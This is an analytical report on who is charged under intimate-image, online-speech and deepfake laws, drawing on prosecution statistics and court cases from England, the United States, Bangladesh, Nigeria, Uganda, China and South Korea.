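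Cases between people who know each other often end without a charge. In Home Office figures for violent offences in the year to March 2025, police failed to identify a suspect in only 1.8% of cases related to domestic abuse, compared with 19.5% of the rest. But victims did not support action in 58.4% of the domestic cases, compared with 36.9% of the others. When the victim knows the offender, police can find him more easily, but the victim is more likely to withdraw. The domestic cases still had a slightly higher charge rate, 7.3% against 5.7%, so easier identification outweighed the withdrawals.

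In the second group, the victim supported the case but police lacked the evidence. A woman whose former partner has sent intimate pictures of her to his friends often has no copy of what he sent, so the proof is on his phone. Refuge's staff describe officers who invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gave him time to delete everything, or who took the victim's phone instead of his. Some officers gave the suspect's phone back with the pictures still on it and advised him not to share them again.

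When police had identified a suspect, the victim supported action, and the case ended in either a charge or a lack of evidence, police charged about 16% of suspects (1,047 of 6,464). If the victims who withdrew had stayed, and police had charged the same share of their cases, there would have been about 1,100 more charges and an overall charge rate of nearly 10%. That estimate is optimistic, since some victims withdraw because the case is already going badly. Persuading more victims to stay would not be enough, because five in six of these supported cases failed for lack of evidence.

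Arrests seem to be much more common than charges. Northamptonshire Police made 25 arrests for 99 reported offences against adults in the year from the end of January 2024. Over the longer period that Jones studied, 4.1% of the offences the force recorded led to a charge.

### Who the defendants are

The best description of defendants is in the Crown Prosecution Service's announcement *‘Revenge porn’ victims are often stalked and harassed by ex-partners*, which covers 50 cases that the service picked at random from the 445 it charged between June 2021 and June 2022. In 46 of them (92%), the complaint was against a former partner. Three involved a current partner, and in the last case the victim was the partner of the suspect's friend. Because the sample is small, the true share of former partners could be between about 81% and 97%.

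Only one of the 50 cases had a female suspect, and only one had a male victim. The suspect also faced a stalking charge in a fifth of the cases, a harassment charge in a fifth, and an assault charge in 18%, though these groups may overlap. Many of the suspects would therefore have been in court even without an intimate-image law.

In Jones's figures, 24% of victims were male among the offences where police knew the victim's sex, compared with 2% in the cases that prosecutors sampled. Men may be less willing to support a prosecution, or more of them may be victims of blackmailers abroad, who persuade a man to send a picture and then demand money. British police can rarely find such offenders, so these cases would end before a prosecutor saw them.

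The review calls the suspects "men or boys" but does not give their ages or ethnicity. The Ministry of Justice's court database records both, so officials could publish a table. Until they do, we cannot tell whether the racial differences in charging that researchers found across English prosecutions also appear in intimate-image cases. Eaton and McGlynn support criminal laws on intimate images but warn that these laws could add to the disproportionate imprisonment of minority men in Britain and the United States. They also cite Uganda, where the authorities have used laws that ostensibly protect women from this abuse to repress women's sexual expression.

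### Florida

Florida made it a crime in 2015 to share sexual pictures of someone online without consent. Fox 4's *How effective is Florida's revenge porn law?*, a local television investigation, found in state court data that fewer than 800 people had been charged since 2017, or about eight a month in a state of more than 20 million. Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, had about 80 cases. Broward County, which has more residents, had nine since the law took effect.

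A lawyer who represents victims told the station that most of her clients want the pictures taken down, which a civil court order can do without making them testify at a trial. For these victims, a case that ends without a charge is not necessarily a failure. Other victims want a prosecution and cannot get one. An advocate described victims whose local police sent them to the police where the offender lived, and those police sent them back.

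Madison Conradis's case shows how these figures may leave out a different kind of offender. Someone hacked a photographer's account and stole pictures from a modelling shoot she had done in 2011, and by 2015 an anonymous person was sending them to her parents and her boss. She had to go to the police several times to get a report filed. She and her twin sister, a lawyer, identified the man themselves as Christopher Buonocore, a casual friend from college who had never been her partner. He had done the same to five others, one of them a 14-year-old girl. In 2021 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years for cyberstalking and sextortion (sexual blackmail). Because the case was federal, it would not appear in a count of charges under Florida's law.

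### People who admit sharing pictures

Far more people admit in surveys to sharing intimate images without consent than are charged with it. In an online survey of 3,044 American adults cited by Eaton and McGlynn, 5% said they had at some time shared a sexual picture of someone without consent. If that held for Florida, which has about 18 million adults, roughly 900,000 people there would have done so, more than a thousand for every person charged since 2017. The comparison is loose because the survey covers whole lifetimes and includes acts that were not crimes at the time.

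Some surveys also suggest that offenders differ from the suspects prosecutors see. In a survey of more than 700 college students, which the researchers described in Public Health Post, 68% of those who admitted sharing pictures without consent were women, compared with 2% of suspects in the prosecutors' sample.

The 68% is misleading because most of the students in the survey were women. Suppose the survey covered 525 women and 175 men, and 68 of the women and 32 of the men admitted sharing pictures. Then 13% of the women and 18% of the men had done it, and at those rates men would make up about 59% of the offenders in a survey with equal numbers of each sex. These numbers are invented, but if women made up more than 68% of the students, men were more likely than women to have shared pictures. Other studies that Eaton and McGlynn review find higher rates among men.

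The students' acts also differed from those in court. The women had mostly shared unsolicited pictures from men with friends, often by holding up a phone, to talk about men who send such pictures. Few of those men would find out, and few police officers would pursue such a case. In a hypothetical break-up where one partner shared the other's pictures, students were less likely to recommend going to the police if the offender was a woman. Women who commit a serious offence may therefore be under-represented in court, though the survey cannot show by how much.

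Former partners would probably be the majority of defendants anyway, since Eaton and McGlynn conclude that most of this abuse seems to happen in current or former relationships. But they also cite a study of 77 busy websites where men posted intimate pictures mainly for sexual gratification and to impress other men. These men may use false names, and the women may never discover the pictures, so these men are less likely to be reported or identified than a man who posts his former girlfriend's pictures under her name and messages her about it.

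### Rebekah VanBuren and Bethany Austin

In each of the two leading American judgments on intimate-image laws, prosecutors had charged a woman over pictures of another woman. Neither defendant had ever been the partner of the woman in the pictures.

The first case is *Vermont v. VanBuren*, reproduced on Justia. In October 2015 a Vermont woman sent naked pictures of herself to Anthony Coon in private Facebook messages. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as Coon's girlfriend, got into his account without his permission, probably because her phone had saved his password. She posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman, so the woman's friends could see them. VanBuren told the woman she would contact her employer, a child-care centre, ruin her and get revenge. She later asked a police officer whether he thought the woman had learned her lesson.

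The trial judge dismissed the charge, ruling that the law violated the First Amendment. Vermont's Supreme Court disagreed in 2018. Justice Robinson applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. She held that the law passed, partly because it covered only purely private matters and required an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown. Justice Skoglund dissented because she doubted that the state should protect people "from their own folly" and thought civil lawsuits would restrict speech less than a criminal penalty.

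VanBuren still won. The court had read the law as not covering pictures that the person shown had already shared in a way that undermined any reasonable expectation of privacy. In 2019 it upheld the dismissal because prosecutors had agreed that the woman was not in a relationship with Coon when she sent the pictures, and had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private. According to VTDigger, no judge dissented this time. *State v. VanBuren* (2020), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, summarised the ruling as making expectations of privacy depend on the context of relationships. Under this approach, a woman who sends a picture to a man she has just met may have no protection unless she can show they had some understanding that it would stay private.

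Bethany Austin's conduct was milder, but she lost in the Illinois Supreme Court (*The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin*, 2019). She had been with her fiancé, Matthew, for more than seven years. Her tablet shared an online account with his phone, so his messages appeared on her tablet, including naked pictures from a neighbour. After the engagement ended, Matthew told family and friends that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did the housework. She wrote a letter giving her side and enclosed four of the pictures and copies of the messages. Matthew went to the police after his cousin told him about the letter, and prosecutors charged Austin with a felony that carries one to three years in prison.

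The Illinois trial judge struck the law down, and the state's Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to two. The statute applies to anyone who intentionally shares a private sexual picture of an identifiable adult, if a reasonable person would have understood that the picture was to stay private and the sharer knew or should have known that the person had not consented. It does not require malice. Justice Neville, writing for the majority, applied a more lenient test than Vermont's court had. He reasoned that a victim loses the same privacy whatever the sharer's motive. He also refused to require victims to obtain an express promise of privacy, because he thought this would impose "the strictures of a commercial transaction" on intimate messages.

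In dissent, Justice Garman used an example from the oral argument in which someone receives an unwanted naked picture after a date and shows it to a friend, saying "look what this person sent me". The state's lawyer conceded that this would be a felony if the recipient knew or should have known that the picture was meant to stay private. Many of the women in the student survey described doing much the same thing.

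VanBuren had the vengeful motive that legislators had in mind, but she was not the victim's former partner. Austin's partner had betrayed her and she was answering what he had said about her, though she still shared the neighbour's pictures without consent. The two results would probably have been reversed if each woman had been prosecuted in the other's state. Under the Illinois statute, it would have been enough that VanBuren took private pictures from someone else's messages and published them without consent. Under the Vermont statute, prosecutors would have had to prove that Austin meant to harm or harass the neighbour, not just to explain why her engagement had ended.

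Neither woman is a typical defendant. A man who posts pictures of his former girlfriend and stalks her has little to gain from a long constitutional challenge, and if he pleads guilty his case never reaches a state supreme court. The Daily Herald noted that the Austin ruling would also affect Nick Sauer, a former Illinois state representative who faced 12 counts of posting lewd images of two former girlfriends. His alleged conduct is much closer than Austin's to what legislators described, though hers is the leading case.

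### Proof of intent

In 2019, the Illinois court found that 46 states had intimate-image laws and that only four of those, including Illinois's, did not require malice. England's first law, in force from 2015 to January 2024, required intent to cause distress.

Requiring proof of intent to cause distress makes it easier to prosecute former partners than other offenders. If a man writes to a woman that he has sent her pictures to her family and that she deserves it, his message is evidence of intent. The same message supports a charge of harassment or stalking, which helps to explain why so many defendants in the prosecutors' sample faced one of those charges as well. A man who trades pictures of his wife on a private forum and hopes that she never finds out does not intend to distress her, so he would have committed no offence under the 2015 law, however many strangers saw the pictures.

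Critics therefore argue that legislators wrote the laws around a motive that many offenders do not have. Eaton and McGlynn list sexual gratification, amusement and status, as well as punishment, among the motives found in research. Fallik, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Revenge Porn*, compared the statutes of all 50 states with what social scientists knew about the offence, and thought that much of the legislation did not match how people commit it. But a motive requirement would protect Austin, the recipient in Garman's example and most of the women in the student survey. Without that requirement, prosecutors could still decline all those cases, but they charged Austin.

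In England and Wales, a new law replaced the 2015 offence at the end of January 2024, the Crown Prosecution Service explains. It is now a crime to share an intimate picture without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. Penalties are heavier for someone who intends to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or who acts for sexual gratification. Threatening to share such a picture is a separate offence.

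### Charges after each reform

The 2015 law created a new offence, so there is no earlier charge rate for comparison. Prosecutors began 206 cases in its first year (Ledward and Agate, 2017). The UK Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a minister's written answer, reports more than 900 convictions by February 2022, or about 130 a year.

Parliament extended the offence to threats to share intimate images in June 2021. The Crown Prosecution Service charged 825 suspects between April 2020 and June 2022, 445 of them from June 2021 onwards. The monthly average rose by about a quarter, from about 27 before the change to 34 after it. Part of the rise may have been a recovery from the pandemic, which disrupted the courts for much of the earlier period.

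Refuge (2023) counted 13,860 offences in 24 forces between January 2019 and July 2022, and The Independent's *Criminal charges for revenge porn still ‘woefully low’ as cases soar* puts the number of charges at 534, or 3.9%. In Jones's later figures, the rate for the year to June 2022 was 5.8%. The increase could be an effect of the new offence of threatening to share images, but it could also come from a different set of forces and from charges that police brought after the first count. In the year to June 2025, the charge rate for threats was 5.1% in the eight forces that could supply outcomes, slightly above the 4.5% for all intimate-image offences in the 25 forces. Refuge's specialist team had not supported a single woman whose abuser had been convicted of a threat. Officers had told some women that they could act only once the abuser had shared the pictures, although threatening to share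 them has been an offence since 2021.

After the 2024 reform, reports rose but charges did not. Recorded offences in the 25 forces rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, while charges went from 236 to 233 and the charge rate fell to 4.5%. Most of the increase in offences came in the final year, the first full year under the new law. End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025) attributes about 13,000 extra recorded sexual offences in the year to March 2025 to two new offences, the intimate-image offence and cyberflashing (sending somebody an unwanted sexual picture). Some of these are likely to be incidents that police would previously have recorded under another heading or not at all. Such reports lower the charge rate even if police work just as well as before.

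If proof of intent had been the main obstacle, removing that requirement should have visibly increased charges. If a fifth of the 5,417 cases that failed for lack of evidence had lacked only that proof, charging them would have doubled the total number of charges. No comparable increase had occurred by February 2026, which suggests that the missing evidence was more often the picture itself or proof of who had sent it. Changing the definition of the offence also does not bring back victims who have withdrawn.

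The apparent fall in the charge rate is less certain, because police had between eight and twenty months to deal with the offences of 2024–25 and several years to deal with those of 2021–22. About 67 more charges for the 2024–25 offences would match the earlier rate, which is quite possible given how slowly sexual-offence cases move. National figures will not show whether including altered images made any difference. The UK Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) reports that a Home Office minister, asked about sexual deepfakes in December 2025, said the government holds no central record of which offences involved them.

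## Online-speech offences: critics, satirists and political deepfakes

When a law forbids publishing false, offensive or humiliating material, police usually learn of an offence from someone who objects to a post, so the complainant chooses the suspect. If the complainant is a minister or a minister's supporter, the suspect is likely to be a critic.

Critics are also easy to prosecute. A reporter signs the article, lives in the country and rarely denies having written it. In the selection model, identification and reach are then close to certain, so the number of defendants depends mainly on how many people complain and how willing the police are to act.

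### Bangladesh's Digital Security Act

The best evidence on defendants comes from Bangladesh, whose Digital Security Act was in force from October 2018 to September 2023. Under the Act, people could be imprisoned for up to three years for publishing "offensive, false or threatening" information to annoy, insult or humiliate someone, and police could arrest suspects without a warrant. The Centre for Governance Studies, a think tank in Dhaka, collected cases from public sources while the Act was in force. *The Ordeal* (Riaz, 2024) reports totals of 1,436 cases, 4,520 accused and 1,549 arrests.

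Riaz identified the occupations of 1,534 of the accused, of whom 32% were politicians, 29% journalists and 9% students. Of the 1,548 whose ages he knew, 82% were between 18 and 40, and 28 were children.

These percentages almost certainly overstate the share of journalists and politicians, because their cases are more likely to make the news. The law minister told parliament that there had been 7,001 cases by January 2023, so the think tank found at most about a fifth of them. The Business Standard's *Politicians, journos prime targets of DSA cases in 5 years* attributes a figure of 21,867 accused to the government, but Riaz's report says the minister gave no such number, and the figure looks like an estimate from the average number of accused per case. If it is roughly right, and the think tank found every case against a journalist, journalists were only about 2% of the accused. Their true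 share is between 2% and 29%.

The figures on complainants are less open to this objection because they show how the political cases began. Riaz identified the complainant in 859 cases. People affiliated with the ruling party, the Awami League, filed 263 of them, and police and other officials filed another 254, together 60%. Many complainants were defending somebody else's reputation.

| Person allegedly defamed | Cases | Filed by that person or their family | Filed by police | Filed by other people |
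|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina | 190 | Not stated | 31 | Up to 159 |
| Ministers | 80 | 6 | 8 | 66 |
| Other politicians | 212 | 93 | 7 | 112 |

Anybody could complain, so a politician's supporters could complain about an insult that the politician was content to ignore. A leader of the student wing of Hasina's party complained that a post about her had damaged his own reputation as a member. One article could also lead to several cases. An MP and two members of the party's young women's wing filed three cases against the photojournalist Shafiqul Islam Kajol for sharing a single newspaper story.

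Khanna and Epps (2025) studied the journalists' cases for the Clooney Foundation for Justice and the same think tank. They show that the 451 journalists in Riaz's tables are 451 accusations against 396 people, some of whom faced as many as five cases. In 63 of the 222 cases, the complainant was not the subject of what the journalist had published. Of the 30 cases they examined closely, 20 concerned ordinary reporting. In one case, a hospital's superintendent filed a complaint against three journalists who had reported that the hospital was spending 70 taka a day on food for each Covid patient instead of the allotted 300. The police acknowledged in their own charge sheet that there had been a slight disruption in the food supply.

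Few of these cases ended in a conviction. Khanna and Epps found one journalist with a conviction and another whose conviction the High Court had put on hold. Almost all the other trials ended in acquittal, and most cases never reached trial. The Daily Star's *Cases Under DSA* reported that cases had ended for only 2% of the people accused by August 2022. But the number of convictions understates the harm the Act did, because journalists were often detained without being convicted. Journalists spent time in detention in 55% of the incidents where Khanna and Epps could find out whether they had been detained. The cartoonist Ahmed Kabir Kishore, whom police accused of tarnishing the country's image, spent ten months in jail before any trial. Mushtaq Ahmed, a writer arrested with him, died in prison after courts had refused him bail six times.

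The Act was sometimes used as its supporters had promised. Among 908 cases over Facebook posts, Riaz counted 95 for harassment and 77 for financial fraud. Hasina's government said the law would balance freedom of expression with public morality, and online rumours did cause violence. In October 2019, four people died when police clashed with protesters angry about a Facebook post they considered blasphemous. But harassment and fraud made up only 19% of the 908 cases, and even the law minister spoke of the need "to stop the misuse and abuse" when he announced the Act's replacement.

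### What replaced the Act

The Cyber Security Act of 2023 kept most of the speech offences but reduced the penalties and gave most suspects a right to bail. The think tank still found at least 71 cases against 447 people under the act by February 2025. After protesters drove Hasina from power in August 2024, an interim government issued a 2025 ordinance that dropped the offences of defamation and of publishing offensive information. The ordinance allowed complaints only from the injured person, somebody that person had authorised in writing, or a member of a law-enforcement agency. Police could therefore still act for an offended politician.

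After the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the February 2026 election, its supporters soon began to complain about online posts. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2026) describes the April arrest of A.M. Hasan Nasim over a cartoon of a government lawmaker. A ruling-party activist had complained, and police used the ordinance's section on online blackmail. According to Prothom Alo's *Concern resurfaces over arrests linked to social media posts*, the lawmaker, chief whip Nurul Islam, told parliament that he wanted Nasim released if the arrest was over the cartoon. Nasim got bail the same week.

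In June, police charged six journalists over reports of corruption by a minister of state. *Bangladesh charges 6 journalists over corruption reporting* (2026), a statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists, says the treasurer of a local press club filed the complaint and also accused the newspaper's acting editor of trying to extort money from him and the minister. The minister said nobody should take action on his behalf.

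The 2026 evidence is a handful of cases that campaigners chose to publicise, so it cannot show whether such arrests are rarer than under Hasina. Police can still get around a narrower speech law, and in several of these cases they did so by using either the Anti-Terrorism Act or a general power to arrest without a warrant.

### Nigeria and Uganda

The cyberstalking section of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 originally covered false messages meant to cause annoyance or insult. In February 2024, President Tinubu signed an amendment that confined it to pornographic messages and to messages the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. CPJ's *3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations, despite reform* (2025) counted at least 25 journalists prosecuted under the Act before the change and five afterwards. Other reports and CPJ's running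 list of cases, *Nigeria Cybercrimes Act*, add at least three more by November 2026, including Daniel Ojukwu, whom a court sent to jail that month to await trial. That is about three a year both before and after the reform, so there is no sign in these small numbers that the narrower wording has protected journalists.

The ICIR's *The powerful Nigerians using Cybercrimes Act to hound journalists* traces ten sets of cases to the people behind the complaints. Eight were politicians, officials or their aides, one was a relative of a former state governor and one was a businessman. The ICIR, an investigative newsroom, is not neutral, because police questioned its director and one of its reporters for more than nine hours after the businessman complained about them, but readers can check the court outcomes it lists. Four of the ten criminal matters had ended in court, all in acquittal or dismissal.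 One took almost 11 months, during which prosecutors never produced evidence that the reports were false.

Ayode Longe of the campaign group Media Rights Agenda told the ICIR that powerful people prefer going to the police over suing for defamation because a suit is slow, expensive and uncertain. He also alleged that some of them pay officers to make arrests. Even without bribery, they have a strong incentive to go to the police, who question the journalist at public expense.

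Journalists are a small minority of defendants under the Nigerian Act, which prosecutors also use against large numbers of young men accused of internet fraud. The misdirected enforcement is concentrated in one section, while the rest of the Act reaches some of its intended targets.

Uganda's Computer Misuse Act of 2011 made "offensive communication" a crime. The Constitutional Court struck down that offence in January 2023, but parliament had already added hate speech and "malicious information" to the Act in 2022. Supporters of the amendment said people needed protection from online abuse and invasions of privacy. In July 2024 a court sentenced Edward Awebwa, 24, to six years in prison for TikTok videos that insulted President Museveni and his family. That November Emmanuel Nabugodi, a 21-year-old who made comic videos, received 32 months after staging a mock trial of the president. Both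 had pleaded guilty. These cases are anecdotal evidence, and the sentences may be unusually harsh.

### Arrests and convictions in Britain

British police also make many arrests over messages. The Times obtained figures from 37 police forces showing 12,183 arrests in 2023 under section 127 of the Communications Act and the Malicious Communications Act, up from about 7,700 in 2019. Courts in England and Wales sentenced 1,119 people for these offences in 2023, about one for every 11 arrests, compared with 1,995 people in 2015.

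Prosecutors and courts account for part of the gap, but it overstates how many people police arrested for lawful opinions. The offences cover threats, hoax emergency calls and abusive messages from former partners as well as political posts. Some cases end because the victim withdraws, and others are counted under a more serious offence. No published figure separates arrests over political speech from the rest.

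The defendant in the best-known prosecution over a joke was eventually cleared, but only after he had lost his job. In 2010 Paul Chambers, frustrated that snow had closed his local airport, tweeted that he would blow it up if it did not reopen. A magistrates' court convicted him, and the High Court did not quash the conviction until 2012. Prosecutors then adopted guidelines against charging people for messages that are merely offensive, shocking or satirical, but these do not prevent arrests. In January 2025 Hertfordshire officers arrested Maxie Allen and Rosalind Levine after their daughter's school complained about their emails and messages in a WhatsApp group. Police took no further action and later paid the couple £20,000 because the arrests had been unlawful.

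Britain and Bangladesh therefore both arrest far more people than they convict. The British couple spent hours in custody and Kishore spent ten months, mainly because of the difference in bail. British prosecutors can also drop a weak case early, while most of the accused in Bangladesh were still waiting for an outcome when the Act was repealed.

### Political content made with AI

Governments now cite AI as a reason to widen speech offences. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) reports that AI-made pictures during the election showed the future prime minister digging a field with a constituent, and that doctored graphics in the style of trusted news outlets attributed invented quotes to politicians. The state news agency BSS's *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026) reports that parliament changed the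 law in June to speed up the removal of harmful and defamatory AI-generated content.

In September the government proposed a further amendment. It would punish spreading rumours and disinformation online with up to ten years in prison, whether or not anybody used AI, according to Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*. The draft also defines "humiliation" to include injuring someone's dignity with the intention of ridiculing them, according to Amnesty International's objections, reported in IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh’s proposed cyber law* (2026). That definition could cover satire, since satirists ridicule the powerful. The draft was still a proposal in late November.

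Chinese police have acted against AI-made rumours since at least 2023, when rules on synthetic media took effect. In an early case, police in Gansu province detained a man named Hong who had used ChatGPT to write false reports that a train crash had killed nine people. He posted versions of the story on more than 20 accounts, apparently to earn money from clicks. The Ministry of Public Security reported more than 2,300 cases from a hundred-day campaign against online rumours that year, but that total wasn't limited to AI-made rumours. The Chinese evidence on AI therefore comes from cases that police chose to announce. These cases suggest that some defendants produce false news for profit, but they can't show how often police treat true but embarrassing reports as rumours.

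In the United States, more than half of the states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Many of them require a label or let candidates sue, but a few, including those of Texas and Minnesota, create crimes. No national body counts the charges, so the number of people charged through the midterm elections of November 2026 is unknown. The best-known court cases are challenges to the laws, which satirists and social-media companies brought without waiting for a prosecution. (Sexual deepfakes of politicians fall under different laws.)

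One such challenger is Christopher Kohls, who in July 2024 posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed a law that allowed lawsuits over deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked most of it within weeks and ruled in 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's criminal law, but a federal appeals court refused to block it, reasoning that it did not cover his labelled parodies, so he had no reason to fear a charge.

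The most prominent American prosecution over a political deepfake was brought under older laws. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to urge them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. Prosecutors charged him with voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count.

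Kramer closely fit legislators' description of an election manipulator and had admitted what he did, but the criminal case against him still failed. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million in September 2024. The fine was for sending the calls with a false caller ID, so the commission did not have to prove that he meant to stop anyone from voting. The company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

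## Sexual deepfakes: who has been charged so far

South Korean police catch more than a thousand people a year over sexual deepfakes, and about six in ten of them are teenagers. South Korea's enforcement is the largest test so far of an AI-misuse law. American and British prosecutors have publicised far fewer cases, and most of the best-known defendants there could have been prosecuted without a new law.

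### South Korea before and after August 2024

South Korea created a specific offence for sexual deepfakes in 2020, but it applied only to people who meant to distribute the images. Police recorded 168 offences in 2023, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's foundation in Gyeonggi province. In August 2024 the press reported on Telegram chat rooms whose members shared fake sexual images of people they knew, and police began a crackdown on 28 August. An amendment that took effect in October removed the need to prove intent to distribute and made it a crime to possess or watch a sexual deepfake.

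Reports to the police had averaged fewer than two a day until then. The Phnom Penh Post reported that police received 476 between the start of the crackdown and 14 October, or about ten a day. According to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024), daily reports averaged 17.57 in mid-September and 2.86 by late October. Offending is unlikely to have risen and fallen that fast, so most of the surge probably came from people reporting images that already existed. In Incheon, police arrested 15 people over about 270 videos distributed since November 2022, according to 설 in *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*.

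Arrests rose too. Police caught 267 people between January and August 2024 and 963 in the seven months after the crackdown began, about four times as many per day. The table shows how the suspects' ages changed. The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added together.

| Period | Deepfake suspects caught | Teenagers | Under 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to 14 October 2024 | 474 | 80% | 15% |
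| January to November 2024 | 573 | 81% | 16% |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 | 69% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,438 | 62% | Not published |
| 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026 | Not published | 59% | Not published |

Children under 14 have no criminal liability in South Korea, so about one in seven of the suspects in the first row could not be prosecuted. The second row comes from The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*.

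The teenage share fell because the number of adult suspects grew faster. At the pace of the first row, police would have caught about 480 teenagers and 120 adults in a full year. In the year to October 2025 they caught roughly 900 teenagers and 550 adults. The selection model predicts this if classmates are easy to identify and adult strangers take longer to trace. But the law also changed in October 2024, and a ban on possessing and watching deepfakes may have drawn in older men who had never made one. The published figures are not detailed enough to separate the two explanations.

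### A percentage that does not add up

The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, an account of a forum in August 2026, says that 1,761 of the 3,557 people caught in the 2025 crackdown were in their teens. It gives this share as 47.6%, but those counts work out to 49.5%. The figure covers all online sex crimes, including secret filming and child-abuse images, so it does not conflict with the 62% for deepfakes.

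Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports that the police announcement of November 2025 also put the teenage share at 47.6%. If 1,761 teenagers were 47.6% of suspects, the total would be about 3,700. Police probably calculate ages from a longer list than the list of people caught. The figures they released in June 2026 have the same mismatch. The numbers of suspects in each age group, printed in 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026), add up to 1,541, although police had caught 1,506 people, and the published percentages are shares of 1,541. A person suspected of two types of offence may appear twice. Either way, teenagers made up between 47% and 50% of all online sex-crime suspects.

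Deepfake offences are harder to count than suspects because the total depends on which laws are included. Police recorded 1,553 offences in the year to October 2025 under the main deepfake law, but 1,827 if they included deepfakes of children, which fall under a separate law. 김 (2026), in *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, reported 1,168 deepfake offences for almost the whole year to October 2026, but 1,176 for January to October alone. The larger number for the shorter period probably comes from the wider count.

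### Are most offenders teenagers?

Victims' ages give some independent evidence of how many offenders are teenagers. According to 백 and 박, a national centre supported 1,807 victims of altered sexual images in 2024, of whom 97% were female, 46% were under 20 and another 46% were in their twenties. If offenders mostly target people their own age, about half of offenders should be teenagers. This suggests that the 80% figure from 2024 was too high and that the later 59% to 62% is closer to the truth, though young victims may be more likely than older ones to reach the centre through a school.

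Many pupils don't regard making deepfakes as serious. In a government survey of 2,145 pupils, 62% of middle schoolers and 48% of high schoolers said people made them as a prank, according to The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea*. A Seoul police investigator told the 2026 forum that many young suspects said they had not realised making deepfakes was a serious offence.

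Some teenage suspects went beyond pranks. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* describes a 15-year-old who made 590 deepfake videos of female celebrities and distributed them through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. Four other teenagers falsely told victims that fake videos of them were already circulating, and used the lie to force them to make real ones.

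A seller's customer list would be the best check on the age figures, and police found one in 2026. They caught a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media since 2023, offering to turn pictures of acquaintances into sexual videos. They then caught 112 people who had sent him victims' photographs and bought the results. All 112 were men, but 김 does not give their ages. An age breakdown would show what share of the buyers were teenagers, although teenagers who use a free app have no need to pay a seller.

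### What happened to the suspects

Police caught 1,438 suspects in the year to October 2025 and formally detained 72 of them, or 5%. These figures do not show how many people the courts convicted.

Children face different procedures depending on their age. 서울신문 reported in *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) that police in southern Gyeonggi finished investigating eight boys in July 2026 for making sexual images of ten girls at their middle school. The boys had done much the same thing, but police sent the four aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to a juvenile court, which can order supervision or a stay in an institution but cannot convict.

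Prosecutors can also suspend a charge after finding that the suspect committed the offence. They did so with a young man who later joined the police. He was an officer at Dongdaemun station in Seoul when detectives arrested him in September 2026 on suspicion of making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew (Jung, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*). Investigators found about 5,600 illegal images and videos in his possession. The earlier case was of the same type, according to 이데일리 (2026, *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰*). If the allegations are true, leniency failed badly here, but one case is weak evidence about the many young people who are let off and never come to police attention again.

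Adults who organise distribution can receive long sentences. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced a 40-year-old graduate of Seoul National University to ten years in prison for making and spreading sexual deepfakes of dozens of women, including fellow students. An appeal court later reduced the term to nine years.

### Fewer offences, more images

South Korean police recorded 26% fewer deepfake offences in January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and attributed the fall to heavier penalties and the government's wider response. But the number of deepfake sex videos up for review by the country's media regulator had passed 17,000 by August, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

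Both trends could be real. Pupils may have stopped making deepfakes of classmates after their schools warned them, while foreign sites published more videos of celebrities. Better detection may also have brought more videos to the regulator, or victims may have reported fewer cases to the police as news coverage faded. A fall in recorded offences would be stronger evidence of deterrence if a survey of pupils showed the same trend.

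### What foreign platforms do not answer

Much of the evidence against an anonymous offender is in the records of a foreign company. The Korea Times reported from the 2026 forum that Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%. The figures do not show how many responses identified anyone. Tracing one person may require a phone number from a messaging service and then an address from an internet provider. If both were foreign companies that each independently answered 58% of requests, an investigator would get both answers in about a third of cases.

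South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police obtain electronic evidence from other countries, although it received an invitation in 2023. By November 2025, 81 countries had ratified the convention.

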